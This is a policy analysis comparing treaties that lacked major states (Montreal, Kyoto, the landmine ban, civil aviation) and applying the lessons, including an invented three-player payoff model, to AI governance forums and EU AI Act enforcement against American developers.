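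China and India were the most important countries to stay out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used less than 5% of the world's CFCs in the mid-1980s, but they expected to need many more refrigerators. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had created a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. The treaty's trade restrictions and the fund came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. But both governments had demanded money, so the threat of trade restrictions alone probably would not have persuaded them to join.

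According to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, the Montreal Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. It had advantages that most treaties lack. A small number of companies made the chemicals, several of them were developing substitutes, and scientists could measure the gases in the air without anyone's permission. Such measurements revealed unexpected emissions of one banned CFC after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China.

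### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for 38 industrialised countries. The American target for 2008 to 2012 was 93% of the 1990 level, according to the text published by MCTIC, Brazil's science ministry. President Bill Clinton did not submit the protocol to the Senate because he knew Congress opposed it, and his successor, George W. Bush, came out against it in 2001 (EBSCO).

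The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, including industrialised states that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was 36%. BuildingGreen's *Russia Ratifies Kyoto* (2004) calls this a share of global emissions, but the rule counted only industrialised countries. Without the United States, the others had 64% between them. Russia had about 17%, so the protocol could not reach the 55% threshold without it.

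Governments then made the protocol easier to accept. At Bonn in July 2001, they agreed that countries could count some of the carbon their forests absorb, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*. At Marrakesh that November, they adopted 39 decisions on how the system would work, and Russia roughly doubled its forest allowance. Russia ratified three years later, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005. Australia did not ratify until December 2007. The American exit therefore removed one country's emissions from the treaty and also let Russia demand more for joining.

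Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final emissions data to check the 36 countries that took part fully. On paper, all of them complied. Only nine emitted more than their targets, and they covered the difference by buying permits or credits, as the rules allowed. Together, the 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

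Most of this surplus was "hot air". The targets used 1990 as a baseline, and emissions in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had collapsed along with Soviet industry by the time the protocol was signed. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that this left 2.2 billion tonnes of unused allowances a year, and that including the United States and Canada would have reduced the surplus by a net 1 billion tonnes. The group would still have complied if either the hot air were excluded or the two countries were included, but making both changes produces a shortfall of about 0.8 billion tonnes.

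The Kyoto Protocol's compliance record also looks better because the final count leaves out Canada. Canada had ratified the protocol, but in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, it gave notice that it would leave. Any member could withdraw on a year's notice once it had belonged for three years, and full compliance was easier to achieve because countries about to miss their targets could leave.

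The United States produced 20% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* reports that by 2005 China had overtaken it, with 19% to the United States' 18%, and that no other country reached 6%. China had ratified the protocol but had no target because it was a developing country, so the treaty did not limit emissions from either of the two largest emitters.

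American emissions started to fall after 2007, mainly because of the recession and a switch from coal to cheap natural gas. In 2012 they were still a few per cent above their 1990 level. Some American states adopted their own limits, but there is little sign that Kyoto changed what the federal government did.

### The landmine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines could enter into force once any 40 countries ratified it. The United States took part in the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China stayed out too. Campaigners estimated in the late 1990s that the three countries held more than two-thirds of the world's stockpiled mines.

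The members have still destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade in the weapons has almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have risen since with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The ban depends less on the absent states than a climate treaty does, because a country that clears its own fields protects its farmers whatever the United States or China does. Under a climate treaty, emissions elsewhere can undo each country's efforts.

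The states that stayed out behaved differently from one another. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War, and has destroyed most of its stockpile. But successive presidents have loosened and tightened the policy, and in 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply mines to Ukraine. China says it has destroyed a large part of its stockpile. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

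Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw from the convention, citing the threat from Russia. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

### Civil aviation without the Soviet Union

Most countries agreed common rules for international flights at a conference in Chicago in 1944, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has maintained them since 1947. The rules cover matters such as pilots' licences, radio procedures and air traffic control. The Soviet Union refused to attend the conference and did not join ICAO until 1970.

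The Soviet airline, Aeroflot, was among the largest in the world, but it flew mostly within the country. The Soviet share of international traffic, which ICAO mainly deals with, was small. Other governments could build the system without Soviet help because two countries with compatible procedures benefit from them whatever a third country does.

The Soviet Union also had to follow much of the system before it joined. A Soviet pilot landing in London had to use procedures that British controllers understood, and Moscow signed separate agreements with the countries its aircraft served. States outside a treaty tend to adopt this kind of standard for their own convenience, but only where they need to connect with other countries.

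Airliners still risked being shot down in Soviet airspace after the Soviet Union joined ICAO. In 1983, 13 years after it joined, one of its fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. ICAO's members responded by adding an explicit rule to the convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight.

### The six cases side by side

| Agreement | Major state outside | Its share of the activity | What the agreement achieved | Did the outsider change anyway? |
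|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | China, until 1984 | No civil power reactors, though it had nuclear weapons | An inspection system covering most civil nuclear programmes | Little before it joined |
| NPT | France and China, until 1992 | 1% to 2% of warheads | Few new nuclear-armed states | France mostly did; China did not until late |
| Montreal Protocol | China until 1991, India until 1992 | Under 5% of consumption | Phase-out of 98% of the substances | No. Both joined once there was a fund |
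| Kyoto Protocol | United States | 36% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990 | Full compliance, mostly thanks to hot air | Emissions fell after 2007, for other reasons |
| Landmine ban | United States, Russia and China | Over two-thirds of stockpiled mines | More than 55 million mines destroyed | The US and China partly; Russia no |
| Civil aviation rules | Soviet Union, until 1970 | Small for international flights | Common procedures for nearly all international flights | Yes, on international routes |

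In the four cases where absence did least harm, the absent states accounted for only a small part of the activity the agreement was meant to govern. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, far more than its share of emissions under Kyoto. If an AI treaty applied either Kyoto's 55% rule or Montreal's two-thirds rule to computing power, it could not enter into force without the United States.

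The landmine ban is the only case in the table with a comparable gap. Its success is hard to copy for AI because the ban's members had their own mines to destroy, whereas most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain.

### Do treaties work at all?

These comparisons assume that a treaty's members do what they promised, and that they do it because of the treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of the evidence, reached the conclusion in its title by combining 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties statistically, including 82 of higher quality. The team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find these studies, Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders.

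The studies covered treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments wanted. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, adds that some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

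For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was associated with better results. According to the published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the team planned the enforcement test before the study began, so the result is less likely to be a pattern found by trying many comparisons.

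The review also found suggestive evidence that treaties had less effect when more countries took part in negotiating them. Effects were larger when measured at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because governments influence one another during the negotiations. If so, a government that stays away misses the most important stage, and the others lose the chance to influence it. The AI summit declarations have no means of enforcement, so the review gives little reason to expect much from them, although it covered treaties and not voluntary texts.

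The review has limits. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and trade flows, the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which shows how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A tiny effect measured very precisely can therefore score higher than a large one measured roughly. The review also covers only treaties whose effects someone had already estimated, a very small share of the more than 250,000 that exist. Earth.Org's article wrongly gives that total as the sample size. An average for environmental treaties can also hide a success as large as the Montreal Protocol.

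### Why a weak result can mislead

Governments choose which treaties to join, and they tend to avoid those that would cost them most. This selection problem affects nearly every comparison between members and outsiders. Researchers see the difference in behaviour between the two groups, but that difference has two parts:

*observed difference = effect of the treaty on its members + difference that would have existed without it*

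Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can overstate what the treaty achieved. Suppose members cut their emissions by 8% while outsiders increase theirs by 5%, a difference of 13 points. If the members would have cut emissions by 6% anyway because their old factories were closing, the treaty itself reduced their emissions by only 2 points. Kyoto's "hot air", the surplus emission allowances held by former Soviet bloc countries, arose in much this way, because those countries' emissions had fallen when their industries collapsed.

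Comparing treaties can make a state's absence look more damaging than it is. The Montreal Protocol included the United States and succeeded, while the Kyoto Protocol lacked it and achieved much less, but American membership was not the only difference between them. Replacing CFCs cost the United States little, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affected its power stations, cars and heating. That expense helped keep the United States out of Kyoto, and would have made the treaty difficult even with American membership. China's growing emissions would have been outside the limits in either case.

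Selection bias also weakens the finding on enforcement. Governments accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with enforcement may work better because their members agreed more from the start. Adding penalties to a treaty that governments disagree about might only lead more of them to stay out.

One way to reduce the problem is to compare outcomes before and after a treaty, rather than comparing members with outsiders. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does this for the tobacco treaty that governments adopted in 2003 and the United States never ratified. It projects the earlier trend in cigarette consumption forward and compares it with actual consumption. World consumption was already falling, and the study found no clear sign that it fell faster after 2003. This method avoids the question of who chose to join, but other changes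 around the same time could still distort the result.

### Comparisons that survive it

After the United States, which accounted for 36% of the relevant emissions, left the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia's ratification. The entry-into-force rule therefore gave Russia bargaining power, regardless of why the United States had left.

If the United States and Canada had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and met their targets entirely by cutting emissions at home, the world would have emitted about 1 billion tonnes less a year, or around 2% of the total. But they could instead have bought surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air", from Russia and Ukraine, which had more than enough to cover the gap. In that case, emissions might not have changed at all. The American absence therefore probably increased world emissions by 0 to 2% in the first commitment period.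 The longer-term effect may have been larger if American membership would have led to stricter targets later or drawn China in sooner, but nobody can observe that.

Comparing a country's behaviour before and after it joined a treaty also helps show the treaty's effect. China's production of CFCs rose in the 1990s, while the ozone treaty still allowed developing countries to expand. Production ended in July 2007, about two and a half years before the treaty's deadline for those countries, under a faster plan that the treaty's fund paid for. China would probably not have closed its plants so early without the treaty and its funding. The NPT's effect on China's nuclear exports is less clear. China joined in 1992, but sold Pakistan parts for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1990s. In 1996, it promised not to help nuclear facilities without IAEA inspections. Its behaviour improved slowly after it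 joined, but the United States was also putting pressure on it during that time.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined the landmine ban between 2003 and 2012, when Russia was already outside it and had a vast stock of mines. They accepted Russia's absence for more than a decade and decided to withdraw only after it had invaded Ukraine. Their security had worsened in other ways too, so Russia's mines alone may not explain the decision. But Russia's absence was not enough to drive its neighbours out until they had reason to fear an attack.

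## Is a forum more credible with many members or few?

A forum with many members has a better claim to speak for the people AI affects, while a small one can usually agree on more demanding rules. Which matters more depends on the forum's purpose. Admitting everyone does little harm to a forum that publishes evidence, but a forum meant to get governments to restrain their AI companies needs the few states that have such companies, and extra members may make its task harder.

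### The countries left out

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's report that proposed the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, provides the best-known figure in favour of broad membership. It found that 118 countries had joined none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had joined all of them. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

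| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The seven countries are the G7 members, and no other country could have joined everything in the sample because it includes a G7 statement. That finding is therefore less informative than it seems. The figure of 118 is more reliable, since it would be the same without the G7 statement. But the Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it did not count countries that took part only through the EU or the African Union.

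The figure is also two years old. In 2024, only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least 15 of the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026 must have been newcomers.

The Advisory Body argued that including everyone is fairer, because people should have a say in how governments control a technology that affects them. It also argued on practical grounds that incidents cross borders and that countries outside a regime can attract business by offering weaker rules. It added that as AI spreads, it will become less plausible that any one group of states can control it, an argument that is most convincing for open-weight models.

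A large membership may also help governments strike a bargain. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap that would combine a common framework for evaluating frontier models with fairer access to AI. Countries without AI developers would then have a reason to support rules that mostly concern foreign companies.

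A forum open to every country may not attract them all. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations to the first session in Geneva, and 30 member states did not. The EU's diplomatic service reported a higher attendance of "more than 170" countries.

### The case for a small group

The writer Moisés Naím argued in Foreign Policy in 2009 that governments should bring together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest effect on a problem. For frontier AI, that number could be very small, since the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

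In a smaller forum, fewer governments can block an agreement. Stokel-Walker reported that Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, thought binding global rules were unachievable in the current political climate. A small group can also discuss things that a large one can't, such as an unrepaired weakness in a model that attackers could exploit.

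The main drawback of a small forum is that outsiders have to trust its members. Two governments that both want their companies to lead could agree to set the threshold for dangerous models well above anything those companies plan to release. Membership based on where the leading developers are today will also go out of date if companies elsewhere catch up.

Some critics want the advantages of both large and small forums. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) ask the UN to give communities and civil society more influence, and to move from discussion towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. They accept that the Dialogue has no legal authority to impose such limits and cannot entirely bypass the United States. Each request is reasonable by itself, but mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits need the consent of governments that would lose power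 if communities and civil society gained influence.

### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

The British government had to choose between a broad and a narrow forum for the 2023 Bletchley summit. It first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to the Financial Times, and then invited China. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden defended the invitation, saying he did not think meaningful multilateralism was possible without engaging China. He was still working out how far China would take part.

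Former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to cancel China's invitation and work with allies instead. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, according to The Independent. She also pointed out that Britain was already removing the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network over security concerns. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that others in Sunak's party also criticised the invitation.

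A week before the summit, Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to involve "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). After China signed the Bletchley Declaration, he said that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought agreement impossible had both been wrong (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

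He was right about the second group. Truss objected for a different reason. She doubted that China would keep its word, and a signature could not prove that it would. The declaration contained so few commitments that it would be hard to catch China or any other signatory breaking it.

Sunak's compromise was to convene two groups, with China only in the larger one. Edelman Global Advisory's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a consultancy's note for clients, says that many Western policymakers accepted, not always publicly, that no agreement on frontier AI could exclude China. Yet the group that made the most far-reaching commitments at Bletchley excluded China, so its promises on testing did not apply to companies under Chinese jurisdiction.

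Other critics thought the summit was too narrow. The Institute for Government (2023) recorded complaints about a small guest list and a gloomy focus on hypothetical risks. This dispute was about who gets to decide which risks matter, unlike the one over China, which was about whether to trust a rival.

### Do people trust larger groups more?

Survey experiments offer some support for broad membership. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge imaginary climate agreements. They randomly varied features such as the cost, the penalties for breaking the rules and the number of participating countries. They varied the number of countries separately from the share of emissions those countries produced, so they could distinguish the effects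 of the two. People in all four countries preferred agreements with more members.

People's preference for wide participation may have little to do with trust. Bechtel and Scheve thought their results were consistent with a norm of reciprocity, meaning that people are more willing to pay if others pay too. Someone who feels that way about petrol prices might not care how many governments sit on an AI panel.

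*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, examines legitimacy more directly. Its experiment, in four countries in different parts of the world, described organisations working on economics, security and climate. People's views depended on both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved. If the same is true of AI, fair procedure alone will not keep a universal forum credible indefinitely. Neither experiment asked about AI, and both measured public opinion, whereas governments decide whether to join a forum or follow its advice.

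### Breadth against depth

The standard argument that extra members weaken an agreement comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. If all members must follow the same rule, adding a reluctant state lowers the rule towards what that state will accept. The agreement then gains breadth (how many states join) but loses depth (how much it requires of them).

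In an invented example, four governments would let officials hold back a new model for at most 60, 45, 30 and 5 days of testing. A common rule that all four accept can require only 5 days each, or 20 in total. Without the fourth government, the other three could agree on 30 days each, or 90 in total, which is four and a half times as much testing.

Downs and his colleagues therefore advised starting with the most willing states and admitting others once they are willing to meet the existing standard. They were arguing against including every state from the start in the hope that membership will gradually change the reluctant states' minds. The UN's Global Dialogue takes this second approach.

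Michael Gilligan objected in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on every member having the same obligation. If the four governments can each promise what they are willing to do, the total is 140 days, and the fourth member adds 5 days without reducing what the others promise. The climate and ozone treaties set different obligations for different members.

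Gilligan's objection applies fairly well to AI. A duty to test frontier models falls only on countries that have them, so Costa Rica could join without weakening it. Letting members make different commitments works less well when a company can move its training to whichever member promised least. Some rules are also useful only if all members share them. An alert system needs one definition of a serious incident, and if 193 governments must all approve that definition, the trade-off between broad membership and strong commitments returns.

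### A three-player example

The Downs argument concerns what states will accept. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked the harder question of whether states will stay in an agreement when no world government can make them. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. A state thinking of leaving must consider that the others may give up on the agreement too.

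Barrett's basic model assumes identical countries, but the countries developing AI differ. The version below has three unequal players: the United States, China and everyone else acting as one. They hold 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 of frontier activity, in line with their shares of computing power. Each player gains 10 times the share of activity that complies with a safety rule. Players gain this even if they don't comply themselves, because a safer AI model is safer for everybody. Complying subtracts 8 from this gain for the United States and 3.5 for each of the other two.

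*payoff = 10 × share of activity that complies − own cost of complying (if any)*

The shares are real, but the payoffs are invented to show how the reasoning works. They are not estimates.

| Who complies | Share | United States | China | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rest | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| China | 0.15 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| China and the rest | 0.25 | 2.5 | −1 | −1 |
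| United States | 0.75 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| United States and the rest | 0.85 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 5 |
| United States and China | 0.90 | 1 | 5.5 | 9 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

No agreement without the United States benefits its members. If China and the rest comply together, they cover a quarter of the activity, and each gains 2.5 but gives up 3.5, so both would be better off doing nothing.

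The United States won't act alone either, though it comes close. It gains 7.5 from its own restraint but gives up 8, a net loss of 0.5. With either partner it comes out ahead, by 1 with China or by 0.5 with the rest.

An agreement among all three leaves everyone better off than no agreement, but it is not stable. If the rest leave, the United States and China still gain by continuing, and the rest get 9 instead of 6.5. China would also gain by leaving, since it would get 8.5 outside, but only one of them can leave and benefit. If China leaves after the rest have left, the United States is alone and losing money, so it stops too, and China's payoff falls from 5.5 to zero. The stable agreements are therefore the United States with China and the United States with the rest, and China and the rest each prefer the one that leaves them out.

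The United States would not leave the full agreement, because the other two members would then give up and the US payoff would fall from 2 to 0. In this example, the United States is the only member essential to every agreement.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

The outcome depends heavily on the American cost of complying. If it were 7 instead of 8, the United States would gain 0.5 by complying alone, and the others would let it. At 9.5, it would gain only if both of the others complied. Full membership would then be stable, because the agreement would collapse if any state left. Above 10, the United States would refuse any agreement. The Trump administration behaves as though the cost were above 10, or as though it doubted the benefit.

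The conclusion that China and the rest can't make an agreement work without the United States also depends on their costs. If compliance cost them 2 each instead of 3.5, each would gain 0.5 from an agreement between the two. A safeguard might therefore spread without American participation, but only if it is cheap.

The example also assumes that all three benefit equally, that everyone can see who complies, and that nobody pays anyone else to join. Its least realistic assumption is probably that the cost of complying does not depend on what rivals do. If American companies lost customers to Chinese ones whenever China stayed out, a loss of more than 0.5 would wipe out the American gain from an agreement with the rest. China would then be as indispensable as the United States. Sunak's argument for inviting China to Bletchley makes most sense if the cost does depend on rivals.

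Barrett assumed identical countries and reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the example suggests. He found that a self-enforcing agreement can attract many members, but mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve separately. When cooperation would achieve much more, countries are also more tempted to leave, and only a few stay. A long list of signatures may therefore mean that a text requires little, as the New Delhi declaration does.

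### What a minimum participation rule changes

Under a minimum participation rule, an agreement binds nobody until enough states, or states with enough of the activity, have joined. In the example, if the rule requires the full share of 1, the rest can no longer get 9 by staying out instead of 6.5 by joining. If they stay out, there is no agreement and they get nothing, so all three join.

A weaker rule produces a smaller membership, and a badly chosen one does nothing useful.

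| Rule for entry into force | Who has to join | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three players | Any pair | China and the rest could start an agreement in which both lose |
| A share of 0.55 | The United States | None. It could start the agreement alone but would lose by it |
| A share of 0.80 | The United States and either partner | China and the rest each wait for the other |
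| A share of 0.90 | The United States and China | The rest stay out and collect 9 |
| A share of 1 | All three | Everyone joins |

A rule based only on the number of members is a poor guide when a few of them account for most of the activity. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by requiring both a minimum number of members and a minimum share of consumption.

Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice showed in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) why even states that don't intend to join may support a minimum participation rule. The other states would willingly vote for the threshold of 0.90, which commits China to taking part and leaves them free to stay out.

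The rule depends on states believing that the agreement will not go ahead without the required members. If the rest refused to join under the strictest version, the United States and China would still gain 1 and 5.5 respectively by going ahead without them, so they would be tempted to waive the requirement. The rest might expect this and hold out. Most such rules also apply only to entry into force, so a state could join, wait for the agreement to start and then leave, unless the agreement lapses when membership falls below the threshold.

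A strict rule also lets the last state to join set its own terms. Without the agreement, the United States would lose 2 and China 6.5, so the other states could in theory demand up to 8.5 in return for signing. Russia used a milder version of this leverage over the Kyoto Protocol.

Including everyone can lower the total payoff. The three payoffs add up to 15.5 when only the United States and China comply, but to 15 when the rest comply too, because the compliance of the rest costs 3.5 and produces total benefits of only 3. If it cost 2.5, their compliance would be worth having, but the rest would still prefer to stay out, because they would get 7.5 inside and 9 outside. The United States and China could then profitably pay them to join, since each would gain 1 and the rest would need only 1.5 in compensation. The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries follows roughly this logic.

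None of these devices helps if the indispensable state does not want the agreement. Every useful threshold in the table gives the United States a veto. A government that thinks compliance would do it more harm than good will use that veto, and the treaty that the others spent years designing will never take effect.

### Did more members turn the summits towards development?

Over the whole series, the AI summits moved from safety to development as more governments attended, as would be expected if wider membership changes what a forum discusses. But the hosts and the US administration also changed, so comparing each summit with the next is more informative than looking at the overall trend.

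| Step | Did membership grow? | New host? | New US government? | What happened to the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | No | Yes, South Korea with the UK | No | It widened to innovation and inclusivity, though the safety text became more detailed |
| Seoul to Paris | Yes | Yes, France with India | Yes | Safety became one topic among several |
| Paris to New Delhi | Yes | Yes, India | No | Development and adoption dominated |

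The agenda began to widen at Seoul, which no more governments attended than Bletchley, so growing membership cannot have started the change. The change of US government cannot have started it either, because Biden was still president. Of the three causes, only a new host was present at every step.

The Seoul ministers' statement also counts against the view that developing countries dilute safety. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it, and it is the most detailed safety text of the series. Conversely, the G20 is much smaller than the New Delhi gathering, but its ministers' statement of September 2026, when the United States was host, had no section devoted to safety.

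Three steps are too few to rule out membership as a cause. Hosts also choose the guests, and a government that wants to discuss development will tend to invite more developing countries, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of membership from that of the host's agenda.

Before the Global Dialogue's first session, its organisers asked people what they wanted and received more than 1,500 written submissions in six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

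This supports the idea that adding governments shifts a forum towards development, and suggests that adding other participants might shift it back. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most. If most non-government groups still favoured safety, the division was probably not just between rich and poor countries, though the published summary does not break each group down by region.

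The split is less stark than it sounds, because respondents could choose up to four of seven themes, so they could support both safety and capacity-building. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, chose both. Respondents also volunteered, so the totals reflect the preferences of interested parties, which may differ from those of all 193 governments or their citizens.

The two aims can also support each other. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) argues that safe AI requires trained regulators, judges, auditors and incident responders. A country without them can sign a safety rule but can't apply it. Aneja and Gupta are more suspicious. They think the Dialogue put opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights, which treated access to AI as good in itself and avoided the question of who profits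 when a risky technology spreads.

The outcome of the Geneva session leaned towards what governments had asked for. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the co-chairs listed four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, unequal capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Frontier safety was not among them, although one of the four main plenaries had been about safe and trustworthy AI. Some specialists at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more encouraged, because they thought the UN Panel's report had widened the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety.

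The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will again have universal membership but new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. If safety gets noticeably more attention there, a forum's agenda probably depends more on who runs it than on how many governments belong to it.

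## What can other countries achieve without the United States?

Other countries' strongest leverage over American AI developers is control of access to their markets. The EU has used it to give itself powers to demand documents, evaluate models, fine companies and order a model off the market, though by October 2026 it had only asked questions. Middle powers, the influential states that rank below the United States and China, could bargain as a group, but so far they have issued little more than statements. WAICO, the organisation China launched in July, has no leverage over American developers.

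### The EU's powers over American models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the developer from these extra duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

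Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the risks developers must address include chemical and biological incidents and loss of control. Ministers in Seoul discussed much the same dangers in 2024 but created no duties. An American company that sells an advanced model in Europe is now legally required to address these risks, regardless of the US government's position on the summits.

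The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. On 11 September, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

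The Commission has started by asking companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

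The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October. It had not named the companies or announced any breach, so it is too early to say how far the Commission will go against a large American developer.

### What the EU cannot reach

A recall would remove a model from the European market but would not stop the company from selling it in Texas or training its successor in California. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but a developer could argue that they do not cover a model it never puts on the market.

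Washington could also interfere, as it did in September with Britain's voluntary access to new models. A company would find it harder to follow a US request to withhold models from the EU, because refusing the Commission could bring a fine. It would have to refuse either Washington or the Commission, or keep the model out of Europe.

Companies have sometimes held products back from Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the United States, and in 2024 it withheld some Llama models that could process images. Apple delayed its main AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025. These decisions show that a large company can be willing to lose European sales for a while, but they mostly concerned privacy and competition law, so developers may respond differently to the AI Act.

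Keeping a model out of Europe would protect Europeans from some of its faults, but it would also deprive hospitals and companies of tools for finding weaknesses in their software. The Commission therefore has reasons to avoid a ban, and developers know this. But developers want European customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, which suggests that, for now, they would rather comply than leave. The tests they run for Europe could also help people elsewhere if the companies sell the same model worldwide.

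### What middle powers could bargain with

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, popularised the idea of joint action by middle powers in a speech at Davos in January 2026. That September, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the statement, and Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The United Kingdom did not sign the statement. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China did not sign either, and questions whether global rules can work without them.

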